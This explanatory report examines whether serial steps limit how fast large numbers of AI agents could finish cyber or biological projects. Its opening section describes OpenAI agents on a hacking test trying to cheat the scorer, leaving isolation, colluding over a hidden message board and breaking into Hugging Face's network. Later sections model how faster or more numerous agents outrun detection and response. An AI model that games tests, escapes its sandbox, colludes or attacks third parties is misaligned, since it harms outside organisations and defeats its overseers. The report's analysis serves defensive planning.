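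From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit an assigned software flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

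Hugging Face inferred from its own evidence that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60 percent, while about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

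Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of its forensic work, which recovered about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, preparation |
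| 10 July | 1,135 | Surveying |
| 11 July | 7,677 | First entry, movement inside |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Further movement inside |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, until Hugging Face cut off access |

Hugging Face said most of these actions "went nowhere", Fortune (2026) reported. Each failure delays a large group much less than a lone attacker, because the group's other members are already trying something else. Hugging Face similarly said that agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

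#### Long searches and sudden crowds

The times of the main breakthroughs show how the stages depended on each other. At about 09:40 on 10 July, one agent found the first lead and shared it. Agents spent the rest of that day following it up, and some asked for access to private datasets. They received a few approvals, but other requests went unanswered. At about 04:40 on 11 July, 19 hours after the first lead, the same agent found a way to obtain data from inside Hugging Face's systems. A different agent gained a stronger foothold 11 hours later, at about 16:00. According to OpenAI, the agents then gained wide control over several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

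Each breakthrough came from one agent, and hundreds of others could then build on it. About 20 percent of the agents on the message board were working on the attack before an agent found the first way in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined the attack after that discovery. New members read the messages and started work.

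This fits the simple model of four searches in a row, but it doesn't show that 700 agents searched faster than 70 would have. The same agent found both the lead and the first way in, so the group depended heavily on that agent for those 19 hours.

#### Delegation and duplicated work

On the morning of 9 July, an agent with an unusually large budget began to organise the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, around 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents later took over coordinating the attack and divided it into "lanes", each with its own group.

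However, most agents did not wait for orders. In the sample from the busiest hour, only 25 of 100 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining.

The main coordinator mentioned "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning. Some of the duplicated work was on coordination itself. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, which made it slow to search. One agent created a personal mailbox to get around this, and about five hours later another agent came up with the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. More agents then adopted mailboxes, and each agent had less to read.

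The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for each item and allowing others to veto a change. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and on 13 July one accidentally posted instructions under another agent's name.

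Wijk and colleagues think that the group, in its wider effort to cheat, achieved several things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. One reason, separate from any division of work, is that agents that had almost used up their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A single agent can't risk its only run this way, but a group of a thousand can continue after losing a few. Even so, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

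At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven coordinators that the investigators considered most important were gone by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs before the budgets ran out.

### How long the companies took to understand the attack

Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nobody saw its full extent because the systems did not connect the warnings or rank them as urgent enough. The agents first got in early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, nearly two and a half days later. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents but could not name the model behind them. By then, the company had changed its alerts so that a serious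 warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Defenders can divide work among agents too. Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack data, so it switched to an open model on its own computers.

OpenAI had earlier warnings but took longer to connect them to Hugging Face. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

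| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board | Agents continued to use such boards |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
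| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to an ExploitGym test | OpenAI began an investigation |
| 20 July | The investigation found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and a week after Hugging Face stopped them. The report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the messages between agents mattered. At both companies, then, the delay came more from the time people took to interpret the evidence than from missing evidence. The extra attacking agents produced far more evidence to interpret, though they did not cause the delay.

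### What four and a half days can show

The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but this is poor evidence that an intrusion of this kind takes days even with hundreds of agents, because the agents weren't trying to be fast. They had not set out to attack Hugging Face. Until 11 July, most agents on the board were pursuing other ways to cheat, and many joined only when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The attack wound down after many agents stopped running and Hugging Face then locked out the rest, not because the agents had finished.

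The agents could have skipped the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They didn't rely on this because they expected a second check of how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had none.

The observed time is still useful as an upper limit. The agents went from a first lead to wide control of the network in less than two days, so the minimum time needed against that target is also under two days and could be much shorter. The incident is therefore evidence against any claim that such an intrusion must take weeks, but it doesn't show that one must take days. It also involved only one network, and noze attributes much of the agents' progress inside it to ordinary configuration mistakes. A network without those mistakes might have taken the agents longer or stopped them completely.

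It is also hard to tell from the duration how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody ran the same attack with one agent or with fifty. The actions Hugging Face recovered average one every 22 seconds, a pace that a single agent might have kept up. But that figure understates the group's activity, because the recovered actions leave out most of its reasoning and failed experiments elsewhere. Researchers could make the comparison in a simulated network like AISI's by giving groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents the same 32 steps and recording when each group completed each step and whether it reached the end.

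## Biological work: culture times, hands-on skill and laboratory automation

When one agent's attempt to get into Hugging Face failed, another could immediately try something else. Biologists can rarely move on that quickly. To find out whether a new version of an enzyme works better than the old one, they usually have to grow cells that make it and then measure the result. The time this adds to a project depends mostly on how many of these waits must happen one after another.

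### Why the next design has to wait

Cells multiply by dividing, so each generation has to exist before it can produce the next. If yeast cells divide every 90 minutes, one cell becomes about a million after 20 divisions, which take 30 hours. A thousand flasks that each start with one cell also take 30 hours to reach that number per flask, regardless of how many AI instances are available.

The biologist then runs an assay, a laboratory measurement of some property, such as how quickly an enzyme breaks down a food stain. Some assays take minutes, but a test of whether cells stay healthy for a week after a dose of a drug takes a week. The biologist has to wait for the result before using it to choose the next design.

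The wait varies widely between organisms. Microbes can fill their culture within hours, while plants are slow to grow and modify. According to the review *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, a round of work on microbes is therefore about ten times as fast as one on plants.

### The design-build-test-learn cycle

Biologists call such a round a design-build-test-learn cycle. They design a set of candidates, such as variants of an enzyme, and build them, often by putting new DNA into cells. They then test the candidates with an assay and learn from the results what to design next. *Towards a fully automated algorithm driven platform for biosystems design* explains that researchers have to go through many rounds because biological systems have so many parts and unknown interactions.

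Universities and companies have built biofoundries to speed this up. *Building a global alliance of biofoundries* describes them as shared facilities where robots and design software help researchers build and test modified organisms quickly. They can shorten a cycle for microbes to "weeks or even days", according to *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*. *In silico design and automated learning to boost next-generation smart biomanufacturing* (Carbonell, Le Feuvre and colleagues, 2020) reports that a centre in Manchester developed a set of microbes that make chemical building blocks for materials in less than 90 days. At two weeks per cycle, 90 days allow six rounds in sequence.

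To see which parts of a cycle AI could shorten, suppose a two-week round of enzyme engineering divides up like this:

| Step | Days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | Reasoning and computation |
| Build | 4 | Deliveries and laboratory handling |
| Test: growth | 4 | Waiting for cells |
| Test: assay | 3 | Handling and measurement |
| Learn | 1 | Reasoning and computation |

If AI made designing and learning instant, the round would take 11 days instead of 14, a speedup of about 1.3. More robots might shorten the handling, especially if samples queue for a machine, but they would not shorten the four days of growth.

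### Width and depth

A project can test more candidates in each round or go through more rounds. Write W for the width, the number of candidates per round, D for the depth, the number of rounds that have to follow one another, and t for the time per round. Then

candidates tested = W × D

completion time = D × t

Suppose a company that wants a better detergent enzyme tests 10,000 candidates in six two-week rounds. With ten times the robots, it can test ten times as many candidates in each round, or 100,000 in total, but the project still takes twelve weeks.

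With only six times as many robots, the company could test 10,000 candidates in a single two-week round. But they would not be the same 10,000, because the company used earlier results to choose the candidates for the last five rounds. A small enzyme might be a chain of 200 amino acids, each of which could be replaced by any of 19 others. That gives 3,800 variants with one change. If the company tests them all, keeps the best, and repeats the process at the remaining positions, after six rounds it will have a variant with six changes and will have tested about 22,500 variants. Testing every combination of six changes in a single round would require about four billion billion variants.

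The company in this example may not need six rounds. If the changes don't affect each other, it can combine the six best changes from the first round in one enzyme and test it in the second. It needs further rounds only to the extent that one change alters the effect of another.

Automation has mainly increased the number of samples a lab can process at once. In high-throughput screening, robots test many samples in plates with small wells, for example to find compounds that might become drugs. The liquid-handling robots of the 1990s made this possible on a large scale, according to *An engineering biology approach to automated workflow and biodesign*. *Pathway Evolution Through a Bottlenecking-Debottlenecking Strategy and Machine Learning-Aided Flux Balancing* describes an enzyme project in which researchers grew about 5,000 variants in 50 plates overnight, the same time a single plate would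 have needed.

After a drug screen identifies a promising compound, chemists usually develop it in successive rounds. In each round they make variants, test them, and use the results to choose the next ones. A screen ten times as large may provide a better starting compound, but chemists still have to carry out the later rounds in sequence.

Doing more in parallel shortens some biological waits. Suppose a vaccine trial has to count 150 cases of illness, and 0.5 percent of the volunteers fall ill each month. Before the count starts, the volunteers' immune systems need six weeks to respond. The count takes three months with 10,000 volunteers, one month with 30,000, and about three days with 300,000, but the six weeks stay the same. Much of the wait in such a trial is time spent collecting enough data, which more volunteers can shorten.

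### Fewer rounds through better prediction

AI could shorten the twelve-week enzyme project much more by reducing the number of rounds. Suppose the enzyme has to become 64 times as active, and the best candidate in each round is g times as active as the best one before it. The number of rounds is

D = log 64 / log g

rounded up to a whole number.

| Gain per round | Rounds | Completion time (weeks) |
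|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 |

If a model can predict which variants will work, the company can fill its plates with better candidates and improve the enzyme more in each round. Even if the model predicts the right enzyme on the first attempt, the company still needs one round to make it and check that it works.

Extra robots can also raise the gain per round, since the best of 16,667 candidates is usually better than the best of 1,667, but the effect is small. Suppose the candidates' activity in each round follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the last winner, and the best of 1,667 is on average twice as active as that winner. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the gain per round from 2 to about 2.26. After five rounds the enzyme is about 58 times as active, so the company still needs a sixth round. Testing a hundred times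 as many would save one round, while a model that raised the gain from 2 to 4 would save three without extra robots.

These numbers are invented, and a real model might predict well for variants close to those already tested and badly for unfamiliar ones. But they show why culture time is weaker evidence about the length of a whole project than it seems. Cell growth limits how short a round can be, but the number of rounds depends on how well people or models predict the results, and prediction can improve quickly. Anyone who estimates a minimum duration by multiplying today's number of rounds by today's culture time is assuming that prediction won't improve.

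### Six rounds with GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have tried a cycle in which a language model does the designing and learning. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the work, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) gives the details. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture containing the working machinery of cells, so researchers don't have to grow new cells for every test. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, which makes a cheap recipe hard to find.

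GPT-5 designed plates of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The target was a fluorescent protein that researchers often use for such comparisons.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, many suggested by GPT-5 |
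| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet and computer access, a rival team's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from the fourth round |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, slightly more mixtures than the sum of the separate rounds. They also give totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, the figures OpenAI uses, which presumably include tests outside the six rounds. By the end, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent below the $698 for the best earlier method. The best mixture also produced 27 percent more protein per litre. Both comparisons come from follow-up tests that staff carried out by hand in small tubes.

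The six rounds took six months, but the mixtures usually needed only 20 hours to react. If all the plates in each round had reacted at the same time, the reactions would have taken five days in total, or about 3 percent of the project. Even at 30 hours per round, which sometimes happened when the laboratory was busy, they would have taken seven and a half days. In the rest of the time, staff did a lot of practical work, including replacing solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, buying new ingredients and improving the cell extract. The last three rounds took two months, about half as long per round as the first three.

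The observed six months are a poor guide to how fast such a project could go, because most of the delay came from things that a better-prepared laboratory could speed up. The reaction time sets a much shorter minimum. Projects that have to grow cells in every round would have a longer one.

The results also don't show whether GPT-5 reduced the number of rounds. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got new tools and read the rival paper, but Ginkgo had improved the DNA and the extract just before, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The study also didn't compare GPT-5 with human experts or a simpler search program using the same robots. Smith and colleagues found basic design errors in only two of the 480 plates, although software had already rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out.

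The cheaper recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the researchers tested one of the best mixtures on twelve others, it made enough of six to detect with a standard laboratory test. People wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

### Advice and hands-on skill

Most laboratories have fewer robots than Ginkgo, so AI more often helps by advising the person at the bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps beginners. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, which together modelled a procedure with both beneficial and dangerous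 uses. They worked without human guidance, and the models' safety filters were switched off.

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) managed this, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or having more than doubled it.

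The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that AI made no difference.

Other results point to a modest benefit. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

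Those six days are an example of how advice can save time in biology without making cells grow faster. When a culture fails, a beginner loses the days it took to grow and has to start again. Advice that prevents one failure removes a whole round of waiting. Better prediction saves time in an enzyme project in the same way.

However, more advice may not replace practice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. Biologists call such skills tacit knowledge because people who have them find them hard to put into words. A beginner has to try, see what went wrong and try again, and even a thousand AI instances can't do that practice for them.

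The trial offers some direct evidence for this. Participants in the AI group could use several models at once and ask as many questions as they liked, but those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This evidence is weak because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Advice can also fail because it is wrong. On one task, the models often gave incorrect answers about which materials to use, so the AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Better models could correct that kind of mistake, but people would still need practice to develop hands-on skill.

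The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its AI group used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 came out six weeks after the trial began. Leading models are now more than a year newer, and people are more used to working with them. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, so even the 2025 models might have helped more if participants had used them differently. But the trial was also easier than real work in some ways, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial's figures, which cover beginners using mid-2025 models in one setting, as an estimate of the worst case.

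### Cloud laboratories

Someone held back by a lack of hands-on skill might pay to use a laboratory where robots do the handling. Arias and Taylor, in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, define a cloud lab as an automated laboratory that lets researchers program and run physical experiments remotely. The customer plans an experiment with the provider's software and either sends in samples or uses the provider's materials. Robots carry out the work, and the customer downloads the data.

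Cloud lab customers don't have to buy equipment, and the robots can work day and night and repeat an experiment exactly. But cloud labs are best suited to work that fits a fixed set of operations, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. The GPT-5 project was a good match because it repeated one procedure with thousands of mixtures. A project that needs a new technique at every step gains much less from using a cloud lab.

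People still do a lot of the work around the robots. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, write that customers still need laboratory experience to set an experiment's objectives and foresee where it might fail. Remote customers can't watch an experiment as closely as someone in the room, so they may notice mistakes later. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) says that human judgement remains essential for interpreting ambiguous results. AI may take over some of this thinking, but it can't do a physical step that the laboratory has no machine for, and some techniques have no robot that can perform them.

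Getting started can also be slow. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only a handful of commercial providers, including Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. A 2025 report by the research organisation RAND found 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide, but most seem to serve only their owners. According to the post, contracts with Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and customers have to work with the provider's staff to translate their experiment into its software and check that it suits the machines. The expense and setup are worthwhile for an experiment that will be repeated thousands of times, but often not for a small, unusual one.

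This part of the delay may shrink. In March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its laboratory, which has more than 70 instruments, to customers through a web browser. An AI agent reads a protocol written in ordinary language and immediately estimates the price and assesses whether the machines can run it. This replaces one exchange with the staff, though the experiment may not be able to start at once.

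### Checks on customers and orders

A cloud lab can also check who its customers are and what they want to do. In 2025 Brockmann and colleagues found that customers generally had to give personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information. At least some providers also screened the kinds of experiments customers ordered. It was unclear how thoroughly a provider could verify a customer's identity, and it can be hard to tell from an order alone whether a project is legitimate or harmful.

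*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on safety in automated laboratories, says that Emerald Cloud Lab requires users to authenticate and checks their commands against a list of authorised experiments. The Effective Altruism Forum post reports that providers also ask customers about their protocols and goals while helping them set up. For now, this slow setup process also serves as a check on customers, and a provider that fully automated it would need another check to replace those conversations.

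Stricter rules were still under discussion in 2026. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes proposals for know-your-customer screening, in which providers verify who is ordering, and for a security consortium of cloud labs modelled on the one gene-synthesis companies run. The forum post recommends screening customers, the DNA they send and the experiments they order, with common standards so that a customer turned away by one company can't go to another.

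Controls that protect a laboratory's machines and staff may block a movement that would cause a collision or a mixture that would react dangerously, but they wouldn't stop a smoothly running experiment with a harmful purpose. For this reason, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for separate biosecurity controls that specify which kinds of request a laboratory accepts and when a person must review one.

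Such a review adds a wait that the customer cannot shorten by running more AI instances. Unlike cell growth, the review takes as long as the provider chooses. A provider under pressure to serve customers faster could cut it from a week to a minute, so an estimate of how long laboratory work takes should list review time separately from the time needed for biological processes.

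## Sequential steps as time for detection and response

A slow project gives other people time to find out about it and step in. For example, a laboratory that reviews an experiment can refuse to run it. A minimum duration shows how soon thousands of AI instances could finish a project, but a defender may only need to know whether somebody could stop it first. If a dangerous project takes at least three months, that delay reduces the danger only if someone notices in time and can act.

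### A race between the attacker and the alarm

The security writer Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this into a condition on three times. Protection time, P, is how long attackers need to reach their goal. Detection time, D, is how long it takes someone to notice them, and response time, R, is how long it then takes to stop them. Protection holds if

P > D + R

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection, so P is zero. The alarm goes off after one second and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, which leaves them 121 seconds to steal what they can. If the window delayed them for three minutes, the police would arrive before they got in.

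In a later article, Schwartau described protection as unmeasurable and advised companies to work on faster detection and reaction instead. Anyone who relies on a serial bottleneck goes against this advice, because a minimum duration is an estimate of P, the protection time.

Suppose an AI agent has just broken into a company's network and needs 40 more hours to finish its attack. It spends 36 of those hours on steps that have to happen in order and 4 waiting for things it can't speed up. The company takes 6 hours to notice an intruder and 4 hours to shut one out. If the agent runs v times as fast, the rest of the attack takes 36/v + 4 hours, while detection and response (D + R) still take 10.

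| Speed of the agent | Attack time (hours) | Time to spare for the company (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 18.4 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 6.6 | −3.4 |

At fourteen times the speed, the agent finishes about half an hour after the company first notices it. If the unavoidable waits totaled 12 hours instead of 4, the company would stop the agent at any speed, because detection and response together take 10. So a serial bottleneck can protect against arbitrarily fast agents, but only if it lasts longer than detection and response combined.

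The delay also has to come after detection. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, adds up the time an intruder needs to get through each barrier and move between barriers, counting only from when a sensor first detects the intruder. A thick wall outside the first sensor therefore adds nothing to the total, which should equal the time the guards need to respond. Likewise, if the agent's 12 hours of waiting come before the step that sets off the alarm, they delay the alarm by 12 hours too, and the company gains no time to respond.

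### How fast intruders move and how long they stay hidden

Security companies publish figures on how fast intruders move and how fast defenders respond. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first entry into a network and the move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 averaged 29 minutes, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. It also reports that intruders were 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

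Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first entry to detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant (2026), Kutscher's employer, attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods in poorly monitored parts of a network.

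Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The two figures come from different sets of intrusions, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't be valid, but differences in the samples are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Breakout matters because it leaves the defender with more than one system to clean up, but it is an early stage of an intrusion, and an attacker who has reached a second system may still be far from the goal.

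CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders, and Mandiant sells investigations and help with the response, so both companies profit when customers worry about them. Mandiant bases its figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Companies that stop an intruder within minutes have little reason to pay for an investigation, so these cases are probably missing from the sample, and the typical dwell time may be shorter than 14 days. But a short dwell time doesn't always mean that the defender was quick, because some intruders reveal themselves with a ransom demand after doing the damage.

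The figures also don't settle what role AI played. *CrowdStrike*, an article in the trade publication it-daily, names attackers' use of AI as the main reason for the faster breakouts. Kutscher, however, writes that most successful intrusions still result from basic human and organisational failures, and doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

One of Mandiant's figures shows that a delay can disappear without AI. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking into a network and handing it over to another. The median time between entry and handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that, during the initial entry, the first group now often prepares everything the second group needs. A defender who had counted on those 8 hours would have lost almost all of them because the attackers reorganised their work, even if no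 step became faster.

An average can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose four of ten intruders break out in 5 minutes and the other six in 45. The average is 29 minutes, so a team that can shut out an intruder in 20 minutes seems fast enough, but it would be too late in four cases out of ten. Attackers with fast AI agents would probably be among those four. A safety case therefore needs the share of intrusions that are faster than D + R, which neither an average nor a median provides. The fastest intrusions already leave a person little time to read and act on an alert. In one case that it-daily mentions, data theft began four minutes after entry.

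### Inspections timed to a nuclear deadline

Nuclear inspectors have long set their schedules by how quickly a state could act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian facilities to weapons. Its 2001 glossary lists goals for detecting a diversion within one month, three months or one year, depending on the type of material. The IAEA's rule is that detection time should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The agency may allow itself longer where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

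When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it makes the severe assumption that the state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has finished the other parts of the weapon. A complete first project took five years in the interdiction model by Brown and colleagues, but the IAEA counts none of the preparation as protection. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, its standard inspection criteria rest on the premise that nobody can rule out a state's capability to convert the material.

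Analysts could treat AI labour the same way, by assuming that a model has already finished every task it could conceivably help with and counting only the time that remains. This estimate would be shorter than a forecast of the whole project, but it would not depend on how many instances someone runs or how fast they are.

The IAEA's rule covers detection and leaves little time for a response. If detection takes as long as conversion, D equals P, and any response comes too late to prevent the conversion. Other governments might have a little longer to act, because conversion time doesn't include assembling the weapon. The prospect of discovery may also deter a state from trying. But to stop a project, detection has to come early enough for governments to agree on a response and carry it out before the conversion is complete.

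### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom-made DNA from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company can screen these orders by comparing the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer seems suspicious. The company can then fill, delay or refuse the order.

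Unlike a network intruder, a customer ordering DNA has to wait for the check to finish, even with faster AI agents, because the supplier keeps the DNA until then. If the result is bad, the supplier can immediately refuse to ship. Even a check that takes a minute can therefore stop a project, provided the supplier recognises the danger and the customer can't get the DNA elsewhere.

Until recently, screening in the United States was largely voluntary. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises guidance from the US health department, which recommends that suppliers verify who receives sequences of concern and that everyone involved keep records. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and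 RNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify customers, screen orders with approved software and report flagged orders. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must also refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

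The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) was introduced by two senators in January. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result in the next session.

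In October 2024, the UK government issued guidance asking suppliers to screen, but the guidance is not legally binding. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules may spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market.

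That incentive matters because ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the whole system. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and want 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers don't screen, since some still wouldn't even if both targets were met.

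The software needs regular updates too. In 2025 researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, and the software companies had released fixes before the study appeared. But anyone who cites screening in an inability argument would have to check the argument again whenever design tools improve.

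*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions to the US policy on synthetic DNA from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the standards agency responsible for much of the work would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both measures would shorten the response if a dangerous pathogen spread despite screening.

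### Long steps that nobody sees

Suppose a project consists of a one-day purchase, which a supplier reviews, and eight weeks of work in a private laboratory. The laboratory work accounts for almost all of the project's minimum duration, but nobody outside the laboratory can see it, so the purchase gives the better chance to stop the project.

The same problem exists in computer networks. Kutscher reports that some intruders have remained for nearly 400 days, while companies typically keep logs for only 90. By the time such a company discovers an intruder who has stayed that long, it has deleted the logs that would show how the intruder got in.

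Someone who notices an attack also needs a way to stop it. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a new flaw on average seven days before a patch for it comes out. A company that notices the attack in that week can disconnect the affected system but has no patch to install.

### More agents leave more traces but less time

A thousand agents that divide a fixed amount of work among themselves may leave about as many traces in total as one agent doing all of it, so they may be no easier to notice. Suppose an intrusion takes 200 hours of agent work, each hour has a 1 percent chance of alerting the defender, and the defender then needs 10 hours to shut the agents out.

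| Agents | Attack time (hours) | Chance of an alert before the attack ends | Chance of an alert in time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 87% | 85% |
| 10 | 20 | 87% | 63% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 0% |

A hundred agents are as likely to set off an alert as one agent, but the alert comes at most two hours before they finish. This example assumes that the work divides perfectly. Agents that repeat each other's attempts do more work in total and leave more traces. If duplication doubled the work to 400 hours, the chance of an alert would rise to 98 percent, but the hundred agents would finish in four hours, which is still too soon for the defender to respond.

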